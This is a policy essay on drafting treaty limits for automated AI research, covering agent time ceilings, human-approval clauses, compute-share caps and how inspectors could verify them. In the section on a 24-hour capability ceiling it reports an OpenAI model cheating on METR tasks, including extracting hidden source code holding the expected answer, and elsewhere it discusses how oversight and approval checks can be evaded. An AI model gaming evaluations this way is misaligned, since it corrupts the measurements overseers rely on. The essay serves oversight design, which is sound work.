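Many ratings would be doubtful. For example, people chose Anthropic's supervision problem, but agents investigated it with their own experiments. An inspector using Epoch AI's wording could call this "little human involvement" and rate it 5. Mint describes Anthropic's level 5 as also requiring the AI to identify the problem, which would put the work at level 4 at most. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", which is fine for following a trend but would be a serious defect in a prohibition.

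The share of research that agents lead depends as much on how tasks are counted as on how each task is rated. If agents lead three of a laboratory's ten kinds of research task, the share is 30% when every kind counts equally. If those three take up 10% of the staff's time and 60% of the computing power, weighting by staff time gives a share of 10% and weighting by computing power gives 60%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the RAND research institute, sorts activities by their relevance to AI systems improving themselves. It reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A treaty could prohibit AI systems from doing either. This might be easier to agree on because it would forbid nothing that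 laboratories admit to doing, but it would not limit the automation already under way. Inspectors could partly check compliance, because a laboratory can record who set each task. However, the record could list a person who only typed "find something useful to work on", which leaves the choice of task to the AI.

### What an outsider would need to repeat a rating

To reproduce Anthropic's 26%, an outsider would need the same work records, the list of tasks and their weights, and the exact version of the rating model and its instructions. Reproducing it would show only that Anthropic had calculated the figure correctly. To check whether the ratings were accurate, the outsider would also need people to rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers.

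The records are the hardest part to share, since a research team's Slack messages contain much of what its competitors would like to know. METR had extensive access to this kind of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic had the right to redact the published version. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't retrace how METR reached its conclusions.

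METR says that even with access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the rate had hardly changed. An inspector would therefore have to see the unreleased models.

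METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of Anthropic's own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If two teams with access to private data can disagree on this, inspectors from rival states probably would too.

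Surveying staff takes less work than reading their messages, but the answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

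### A 24-hour ceiling on capability

A treaty could avoid judging how a laboratory works by limiting the models themselves. It might forbid the use in AI research of any model "able to work on its own for 24 hours". The drafter might be thinking of the best-known measure, METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the measure is not continuous running time. The two are easy to confuse, as when Anthropic wrote in June that METR had found Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like running time.

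Even if the treaty clearly specifies the time horizon, measuring it is a problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

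| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Kept |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable | Broken |

Without misreporting the test, OpenAI could cite the first row to show that it had stayed within the limit, and another government could cite either of the other rows to show a breach.

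If the treaty specified METR's standard method, two inspectors would agree on 11.3 hours, but the interval around that figure runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the data don't show whether the model is above or below 24. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. The method also counts cheating as failure, which lowers the score of a model that cheats, so a laboratory close to the ceiling would have a reason to leave the cheating in. It might not even need to change the model, since METR believes prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

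METR did conclude, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable, but a numerical ceiling is supposed to remove the need for this kind of judgement. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

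Scales that are not based on hours also have problems with their definitions. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an online essay, proposes levels such as "3x AI", a model as useful to an AI company as making its employees work three times faster. One reader objected that companies now use older models to generate and grade the training data for new ones. Faster employees might not have been able to do that work instead, so a fairly ordinary model could already exceed 2x. The essay's author replied that the definition was meant to cover only work that employees would otherwise do, and admitted that this made it less precise. The reader then pointed out that this definition could miss a model that is poor at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training exercises that it sets off very rapid progress. A treaty's lawyers would quickly find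 both problems.

A treaty could still use capability tests to decide when to look more closely. If a high score on any of METR's three methods led to extra inspections, a mistaken score would waste some of the inspectors' time, whereas under a ban it would lead to a false accusation or a missed breach.

### Engineering and research in the same log

A drafter who chooses to limit the use of agents might want to let them do the engineering and reserve the research for people. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide the best evidence on whether the two can be separated. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, a budget for GPU time and access to the open web.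 The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents failed at judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their hypotheses on small datasets, gave up the ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

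Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, which makes it less likely that the first setup caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. They also leave open whether progress at the leading AI companies comes mainly from open-ended research or from improving a well-specified score. This matters for a treaty because agents are already good at improving such scores, and a rule that exempted that work as "engineering" might exempt most of what drives progress.

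A treaty could not separate research from engineering by the quality of the result. Kirgis and colleagues needed each paper graded by experts who had spent months on the same question, and inspectors will rarely have such experts. A laboratory could also run a thousand poor attempts for every good one, and all would look alike while running.

Separating engineering from research by activity is not much easier. During one of the runs, the agent fixed four crashing GPU machines, abandoned its hypotheses one after another and caught a statistical error in its own replication. The first is engineering, the second is research, and the third could be either, but all three would appear in the log as commands from the same account. If the laboratory records who made these decisions, an inspector can establish from the log that people set the question and the agent chose the experiments, regardless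 of how bad the resulting paper was.

The study also shows why "unattended" needs a definition. The researchers documented that they fixed a bug in the software that ran the agent, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. These runs were attended if any human contact counts, even though nobody told the agents which experiment to do next.

### A clause on unattended work

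A first draft can use three things inspectors can observe: how long the agent ran, who set its task, and who chose its next experiment. The wording and numbers are illustrative.

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from operating an AI agent in an unattended run of more than 24 hours. A run begins when the agent starts work on a task and ends when the agent stops. A run is unattended if the agent carries out experiments that no named person chose. An experiment is a job that trains or tests an AI model. The facility shall record who set each task and who chose each experiment.

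A laboratory could get around a 24-hour limit on runs by using a script to stop the agent after 23 hours and 50 minutes and restart it a minute later with its notes. The laboratory could then truthfully say that no run lasted more than 24 hours. The agents in the Kirgis study could keep a running research log, and a similar log would give a restarted agent most of what it needs to continue.

A laboratory could evade a limit on an agent's hours by restarting the agent, so the drafter can count hours against the task instead of the run. Stopping the agent then pauses the count without resetting it. The laboratory might still give the restarted work a new task number, so the clause also has to say when two tasks count as one. Joining any two tasks where the second uses files from the first would be too broad. At a company where Claude writes most of the code, nearly every agent starts from something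 another agent wrote, so all the company's work would become a single task. A narrower rule could join two tasks only when the second uses the agent's own notes, memory or conversation from the first.

The other loophole is for one agent to divide its task among others, each of which runs for less than a day. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment worked for 800 cumulative hours, which 40 agents working in parallel could complete in 20 hours. To prevent this, the clause has to count the hours of all the agents together and treat a task that one agent gives another as part of the original task.

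With both repairs, the clause reads:

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from operating AI agents for more than 24 unattended agent-hours on one task. The count begins when an agent runs an experiment that no named person chose, and it includes every hour that any agent then works on the task. An experiment is a job that trains or tests an AI model. A person chooses an experiment by identifying it in a log entry made after the results of the agent's previous experiment are available. The count returns to zero only when named persons have chosen the next experiment of every agent on the task. Stopping or restarting an agent does not reset it. Work that starts from the notes, memory or conversation of an earlier run belongs to the same task, and a task that an agent sets for another agent is part of the first agent's task. The facility shall record who set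 each task, who chose each experiment and when each agent worked. If the record does not show who chose an experiment, it is treated as one that no person chose.

Suppose an engineer sets a task on Monday morning, and at 10:00 the agent starts an experiment it chose itself. At 12:00, when the count is at two agent-hours, it brings in three more agents. The four agents use four agent-hours every hour, so they reach the limit of 24 at 17:30. If the laboratory stops them at 17:00, the count stays at 22. If it restarts them at 08:00 on Tuesday and nobody chooses their next experiments, they reach the limit at 08:30. Two inspectors with the same log would calculate the same times.

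The six-day runs in the Kirgis study would have broken this rule by the second day. None of the three interventions named an experiment, so none would have reset the count. The rule would therefore prohibit a study of whether agents can do AI research, unless the treaty made an exception for it. It would also cover an agent that spends two days making training code faster, if the agent picks each attempt itself, even though many people would call that engineering. The agent that stopped Anthropic's training jobs from crashing finished in about two hours, well within the limit.

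Inspectors checking the clause would see times, accounts and job numbers, but a laboratory could keep the contents of its experiments private. The 24-hour limit is harder to defend than the clause's wording. The longest stretches in the Claude Code study were under an hour, so the limit would barely affect that kind of use, but agents inside AI companies may already work alone for much longer. Faster models also do more research in an hour, so a fixed limit would allow more research over time.

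The clause also has the same weakness as the ban on chains of training runs. An engineer could log the agent's suggestion as her own choice each morning, which would reset the count to zero and let the agent work on the same problem for a year.

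## Limits that require human approval

An engineer can get around both draft clauses above simply by giving her consent. The second kind of limit regulates that consent by requiring a particular person to approve specified decisions before they take effect. The point where work stops to wait for that person is called an approval step.

In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues discussed that proposal in a workshop and found that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. A legal commentary in National Law Review proposes a more practical version, in which firms would document a person's approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. Firms would also name a senior individual who answers for the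 system, much as broker-dealers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. That individual would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so. An inspector can confirm the individual's name and authority from company documents, but not whether the individual understands the system well enough.

### Which decisions, and what each one records

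An approval step needs a moment at which work can stop. Some decisions in AI research have one and some barely do.

| Decision | Moment at which work can stop | Record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The cluster's scheduler accepts the job | Account, time, chips requested, starting weights | Whether the person who submitted the run chose it |
| Changing a training method | Somebody merges new code into the training software | The changed lines, their author, the reviewer's account | Whether the change matters |
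| Adopting a new internal model | Staff or agents first gain access to it | A dated change in access permissions | What they will use it for |
| Setting research priorities | Often none; the nearest is a grant of compute or staff to a project | Budgets, project lists, minutes | Who had the idea, and which options never reached the meeting |

The first and third rows suit a treaty best, because the event happens once and a machine records when. Which jobs count as training runs is a separate problem of definition. Changes of method are harder to cover, because a correction to a misspelt variable and a new optimizer both arrive as merged code. Requiring approval for every merge would overwhelm the approver, while requiring it only for "significant" merges would bring back the judgement the drafter is trying to remove.

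Decisions about research priorities leave the worst records for inspectors to check, which is unfortunate because the agents in the Kirgis study failed at choosing what to pursue. A drafter could require human approval for grants of compute and accept that inspectors will not see the discussions behind them.

### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose several measurements that could support an approval rule. The most useful to an inspector is a permission list, which sets out the actions AI systems may take and the level of human review each one needs, if any. It would typically cover modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as moderate to high, because a company that uses agents must already have decided what they may do and would only have to write it down. An inspector could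 compare the list with the cluster's access controls to check whether an agent's account actually lacks permission to start a large run.

A company's list of actions that AI agents cannot take without human approval can differ from practice, because the company may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much scrutiny. The entries have to be specific enough to mean something and general enough to compare laboratories with different infrastructure. Detailed lists could also expose security holes, so a company might agree to tell a foreign inspector that agents cannot change production code on their own, but not which repositories the agents can write to.

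A second proposal is to survey researchers about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up training runs, dividing compute among teams and deploying models. For each decision, researchers would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant modification, and what oversight people exercised. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run, so that researchers answer when the decision is made. They rate feasibility as only low to moderate because each company must first settle which decisions are high-stakes. They also warn that the answers are subjective and that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Under a treaty, researchers would have more reason to understate it, because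 an honest answer could be evidence of a breach.

Software could also record how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, directing an AI assistant or reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues call this moderately feasible if companies can handle the privacy objections. Inspectors could use the records to check whether staff spend any time on review. If a laboratory logged 5,000 approvals in a month and its staff spent a total of 40 hours reviewing AI output, each approval got less than half a minute on average. But time is a poor guide to quality, and the software can't measure how hard someone is thinking or record what they work out away from the screen.

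### Why a signature is easier to check than a review

An approval leaves an account name, a time and a copy of what the approver signed, all of which an inspector can verify in minutes. A review is harder to verify, because it means reading the request, understanding it and being prepared to refuse, and most of that happens in the approver's head. The laboratory could record when she opened the file and how far she scrolled, but she can open a file and scroll through it without reading it.

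The number of refusals is also ambiguous evidence. If an approver has signed 4,000 requests and refused none, she may be careless, or the laboratory may send her only requests that colleagues have already checked.

Experiments give good reason to expect careless approvals, even from conscientious people. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flying task, some of them with a computerized aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. When it recommended the wrong action, some followed it even though the other instruments were accurate and contradicted it. Psychologists call both errors automation bias.

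Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and about 46%.

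*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) covers work closer to the sort an approver would see. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because AI tended to get it wrong. Those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

None of these experiments tested researchers approving AI agents' requests, so they don't show how often a researcher would approve a bad one. Mistakes were also far more frequent in the radiology experiment than they would be with a good agent. Rarer mistakes probably make the problem worse for a treaty, because a person who has seen 500 sound requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

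Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct way to measure human review. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, note what kind of human review each piece received, and count the defects found later. If the reviewed work had as many defects as the rest, the review was not reducing them. They think this would take more effort than their other oversight measurements, and companies may define review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

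### How weapons negotiators and the EU worded the problem

Governments have spent more than a decade negotiating a similar question about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person stepping in. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace the dispute to the phrase "meaningful human control". Supporters took the phrase to imply that a person makes constant, analytical decisions, while other states held that the human involvement needed depends on the circumstances. The chair of the expert group proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise, which most states endorsed in 2025.

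They endorsed the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the laws of war already implicitly require human control and judgement. The United States called control and judgement useful guidance and denied that they were existing legal requirements. India and Israel had reservations, such as whether the phrase applied to design and deployment as well as use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists the questions before states that year, including whether a person can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target. For AI research, the same question would be whether approving a project covers what the agents later choose to do.

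The experts did try to fill the phrase with content. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of that December, has five measures for ensuring human judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
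- a way to deactivate the system in time;
- a defined perimeter, with use only against military objects.

An inspector could check duration and number of engagements, but "due regard for ethical considerations", which the draft includes under the first measure, leaves no record. The draft also says that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", a provision that no one could ever show a state had breached.

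The second measure has people set the bounds of the whole operation instead of approving each shot. A treaty on AI research could borrow this approach by letting one person approve a project with a fixed amount of compute, an end date and a list of permitted actions, and leaving the agents free within those bounds. This needs far fewer approvals, but the approver has to judge the work before seeing any of it.

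In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve the detail in the July draft, including a requirement that the operation of autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Much of that detail was missing from the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. The report dropped all four adjectives, along with the references to design and development. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The loss of traceability would matter most to an inspector, because traceability connects an outcome to somebody's decision.

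States soon interpreted the agreed wording differently. In an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control. Austria's delegate regretted the loss of important paragraphs and warned against myriad national interpretations. In another automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

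The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The phrase attracted support partly because each side could keep its own reading, though some might say a specific number of engagements would have been easier to agree on. The December draft also contains no international inspections, so its drafters never had to find words that two inspectors would apply in the same way.

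Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to build high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. An inspector can test whether the stop button works, but it is harder to check whether an overseer stayed alert. The article requires only that the system be supplied in a way that enables her to do so.

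Its fifth paragraph is much closer to an approval step. Where a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Records can show how many people confirmed a match, whether they did so separately, and whether anyone acted on it before they had finished. A laboratory under a similar rule could still find two people who sign without checking.

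### How many reviewers would 30,000 agents need?

Approving every decision that agents make would take an enormous staff. Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents at once, roughly the number on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. Suppose each agent makes one decision an hour that needs approval, and a proper review takes ten minutes. The last two figures are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic.

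The agents would then produce 30,000 requests an hour, which would take 5,000 hours to review at ten minutes each. The laboratory would therefore need 5,000 reviewers on duty at all times. Because agents work all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40, the full staff would be about 21,000, not counting cover for holidays.

If the laboratory had only 500 reviewers on duty, each request would get one minute. The laboratory could therefore easily comply on paper with a rule that required approval without limiting workload, but the approvals would be the kind that the experiments give reason to distrust.

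The drafter can reduce the number of approvals instead. A laboratory with 30,000 agents and 50 reviewers on duty could handle 300 requests an hour at ten minutes each, or one for every 100 agent-hours of work. The previous section's ceiling of 24 unattended agent-hours would be more demanding. If all the agents worked on separate tasks up to that limit, people would have to choose 1,250 experiments an hour, which would take about 208 people at ten minutes each.

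An AI system could read all the requests first and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. This might be the only practical arrangement, but the approver would then rely on automated advice of a kind people tend to accept. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling justification for trusting those systems. A treaty that allowed AI screening would need to state who must provide that justification.

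### How many approvals an inspector must open

Suppose that 1% of a very large set of approvals were never reviewed, and that an inspector can recognize such a record when she opens it. She picks records at random. Each one has a 0.99 chance of being properly reviewed, so the chance that all of the first *n* are is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99^n. She wants this chance to be at most 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record:

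0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1

If 1% of approvals were never reviewed, an inspector needs to check 299 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number is about the same for 100,000 approvals as for ten million, but it depends heavily on how rare the unreviewed ones are. She would need 59 records if 5% were never reviewed, and about 3,000 if only one in a thousand was.

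If inspectors find no unreviewed approvals in 300 records, that is good evidence that the unreviewed share is below about 1%. In a laboratory with a million approvals, up to about 10,000 could still be unreviewed.

The required sample size also depends on how many bad records the inspector recognizes. If she notices only half of them, the rate she can detect falls to 0.5% and the sample has to grow to about 600. If a careless approval looks the same as a careful one, no sample is large enough. The records therefore have to include facts that can reveal careless approval, such as an approval four seconds after the request arrived, a file that nobody opened, or 90 approvals by one person in an hour. The inspector must also choose the sample herself, because a laboratory would pick tidy records.

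Drafters have to decide how to treat a single bad record. If a conscientious laboratory misses one approval in a thousand, a sample of 300 records has about a 26% chance of including a miss. If one bad record is a breach, about a quarter of the inspections at such laboratories will end in an accusation. A treaty might instead have inspectors open another 300 records after finding the first bad one, and set the total number of bad records that counts as a breach.

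### A clause on approval

The clause below and its numbers are illustrative. The clause applies only to a short list of decisions, which keeps the workload manageable.

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from carrying out a listed decision before an approver has approved it. The listed decisions are (a) starting a training run above the size in the Annex; (b) starting such a run with a training method that differs from the one last approved; (c) giving AI agents access to a model that agents at the facility have not used before; and (d) assigning more than 1% of a facility's monthly chip-hours to a new project. Each request shall cover one training run, model or project. An approver is a person whose name and qualifications the facility has entered in a register open to inspectors. Approvers shall sign with credentials that no other person and no AI system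 can use. An approver may not have helped to prepare the request, and may not report to anyone who did. The request shall state what will change, the compute required, which AI agents helped to prepare it and the results of the tests in the Annex, and shall include a case against approval, written by a person who did not help to prepare the request. An approver may decide no more than 12 requests a day, and may not approve a request within 30 minutes of opening it. An approver may refuse any request and may suspend an approval already given, and the facility may not penalize the approver for doing so. The facility may resubmit a refused request only with a written account of what has changed, and the same approver shall decide it if available. The facility shall keep each request, with the times at which the approver opened and decided it, for five years. A listed decision without a complete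 record counts as unapproved.

Paragraph 5 gives an approver time to review a request but cannot ensure that she does. Suppose a request to start a large run reaches her at 09:00 and she opens it at 09:05. If she approves it at 09:12, the facility has breached paragraph 5. If she spends the half hour on the phone and approves it at 09:40, the facility has complied.

Inspectors can easily check the paragraphs on the register, the signatures and the times. They can partly check an approver's independence, since an organization chart shows who reports to whom, but most employees of an AI company gain when it moves faster, and many own shares in it. An approver from outside the company would be more independent but would also see its most valuable secrets. The protection against penalties is the weakest part, because a company can pass over an awkward approver for promotion and give another reason.

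The clause still uses "training method", which the drafters would have to define, perhaps as the training code and its settings. An inspector could then check that a run's code matched the approved version without having to read the code. But every bug fix would count as a change, so a laboratory would need new approval before its next large run. Some delay is probably acceptable for large runs, which are few. It would cripple small experiments, but those fall below the size set in the Annex and so don't need approval.

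Laboratories will try to put more into each request. The first paragraph prevents one signature from covering 40 runs, but the description of a single run can still be 200 pages, too long to read in half an hour. A page limit would help, although the agents that prepare the request would then decide what to leave out. The written case against approval is partly meant to restore what they omit.

The 12-request limit also caps the pace of the listed decisions, since twenty approvers could decide at most 240 requests a day. The laboratory could raise that cap by registering more approvers, and unless the Annex set minimum qualifications, these might be anyone willing to sign.

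A treaty could also let inspectors test the approvers. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which an AI system follows instructions to subvert research, to see how often the company's oversight catches it. Inspectors could similarly add flawed requests to an approver's queue, such as one that lists a tenth of the compute a run would actually use, and block the run whatever she decides. Her signature would be evidence of how carefully she reviews requests, which the ordinary records can't provide. But the inspectors would need the company's help to write a believable request, and the company would have a strong incentive to warn its approvers that one was coming.

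## Limits on the share of computing power

The third kind of limit caps the compute that a laboratory uses for automated AI research. Every experiment needs chips, so a cap can constrain research even when approvers sign requests without reading them. The cap can be a share, such as 10% of the laboratory's research compute, or an absolute amount, such as a fixed number of chip-hours a month. Inspectors can count the chips and check the cluster's scheduler, which logs every job, but they still have to agree on what each chip-hour was for.

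### What goes into the fraction

A share cap limits the compute used for automated AI research (the numerator) as a fraction of all the laboratory's research compute (the denominator). It is not obvious what to count in either. Suppose a cluster of 125,000 chips runs for 30 days, which supplies 90 million chip-hours. The table divides up those chip-hours, in millions.

| Use of compute | Units | What the drafter must settle |
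|---|---|---|
| Running the agents that do research | 3 | Whether the agents' own running cost counts, or only their experiments |
| Experiments that agents design and run | 5 | Who designed an experiment if an engineer edited the agent's plan |
| Experiments that people design and agents run | 12 | Whether running an experiment is enough to make it automated |
| Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model writes | 6 | Whether producing it is research |
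| Experiments that people design and run | 19 | Whether an agent's help with the code matters |
| Final training runs | 5 | Whether they belong in the denominator |
| Product use, meaning models answering customers | 40 | Whether any of it is research |

The first six rows add up to 50 units of research compute. If the numerator covers the compute used to run the agents and the experiments they design, the share is 8 out of 50, or 16%, which exceeds a 10% cap. If it covers only the experiments they design, the share is 5 out of 50, or 10%, and the laboratory complies. If it covers every experiment that an agent runs, whoever designed it, the share is 40%, and adding synthetic data raises it to 52%.

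The share should include the computing power used to run the agents, because an agent that spends its time reading and rewriting training code may need few experiments. It is less clear whether to include experiments that people design and agents run. Someone who worries mainly about the speed of AI progress would count them, since agents are best at carrying out a fixed plan, while someone who worries mainly about people losing control might not, because a person chose the experiment. There is also a case for counting the generation of synthetic data, though it seems routine, because one objection to the "3x AI" definition was that a model could set off rapid progress just by mass-producing training exercises.

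### What companies could report and what outsiders know

Chan and colleagues propose two measures of compute. The first is how a company divides its FLOP among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running finished models within the company, including as research agents, while external deployment means running them for customers. Comparing these two uses helps to separate automation from growth, since a company that had only gained customers would see external deployment rise faster. Chan and colleagues think this measure is fairly feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs. Sorting the compute by use is harder, and they suggest software that labels each job as it enters the cluster.

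This measure would show the 3 units that the agents use themselves, but it would count all experiments together, whoever designed them. The Institute for Progress wants companies to disclose the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones, which is 5 to 31 in the hypothetical month. That ratio leaves out the compute that the agents use themselves, so an inspector would need both measures to calculate the 16%.

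Chan and colleagues' other measure is compute as a percentage of all research spending, including salaries. It is easy to calculate from accounts that companies already keep, but it would make a poor treaty limit. Suppose a laboratory spends $80 million on research compute and $20 million on staff, a compute share of 80%. If it replaces half its staff with AI agents that use $10 million of compute, the share rises to 90%. The share would also rise to 90% if the laboratory instead kept all its staff and spent another $100 million on a bigger training run, with no extra automation.

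Little is public about how AI companies divide their computing power. The Institute for Progress says that disclosure rules cover almost none of this information and recommends that companies publish it voluntarily. Chan and colleagues consider the breakdown highly sensitive and suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals. These totals would not help an inspector check one laboratory.

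Outsiders have estimated a different share, the part of research compute spending that goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024. Using stock-market filings, they estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, and the figures don't show how much of that work agents did. Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, but it relied on press reports for Anthropic and could not separate out staff costs.

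*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists "No data available" for the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. It does quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Without a starting level, the current share can't be determined. It must have started at 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, well under a 10% cap, or from 0.5% to 50%, far over it.

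### Two ways to comply without changing anything

A company could argue that product use is partly research, because customers' conversations show where a model fails. If it persuaded the treaty body to count all 40 units of product use, the denominator would grow from 50 to 90 units. The share of automated research would fall from 16% to 8.9%, below the cap, without any change in how the company used its chips.

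This sort of problem arises even when nobody is trying to cheat. When Denain and Wu excluded MiniMax's video models, its share for final training runs fell from 22.6% to about 12%. They warn that this is too low, because they could subtract the video models' training from the numerator but had no data to subtract the video research from the denominator.

A strict definition of research would stop the relabelling, but the laboratory could still lower the automated share by doing more research of other kinds. If it uses 8 units of compute for automated research, it could bring that share down to 10% by adding 30 units of experiments that people design, which would raise its total research compute from 50 units to 80. The cap would then increase AI research, which is presumably the opposite of what its supporters want.

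The amount of automated research that a fixed share allows also grows with the cluster. Under a 10% limit, a laboratory with 50 units of research compute may use 5 for automated research. If its research compute triples to 150 units, it may use 15. An inspector would find the laboratory compliant in both years, although its automated research had tripled. Such growth is realistic. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. These figures include compute for products, and spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, but a share agreed in one year could still allow several times as much automated research by the next.

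An absolute cap avoids both problems because it has no denominator, but one number has to suit every laboratory. A cap of 5 units would let a laboratory with 10 units of research compute use half of it for automated research, while a laboratory with 500 units could use only 1%. That may be acceptable if the danger depends on the total amount of automated research, but the largest companies would object, and each would have a reason to split into several smaller companies. The cap would also need revising as agents get more done with each chip-hour.

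### Where a percentage might come from

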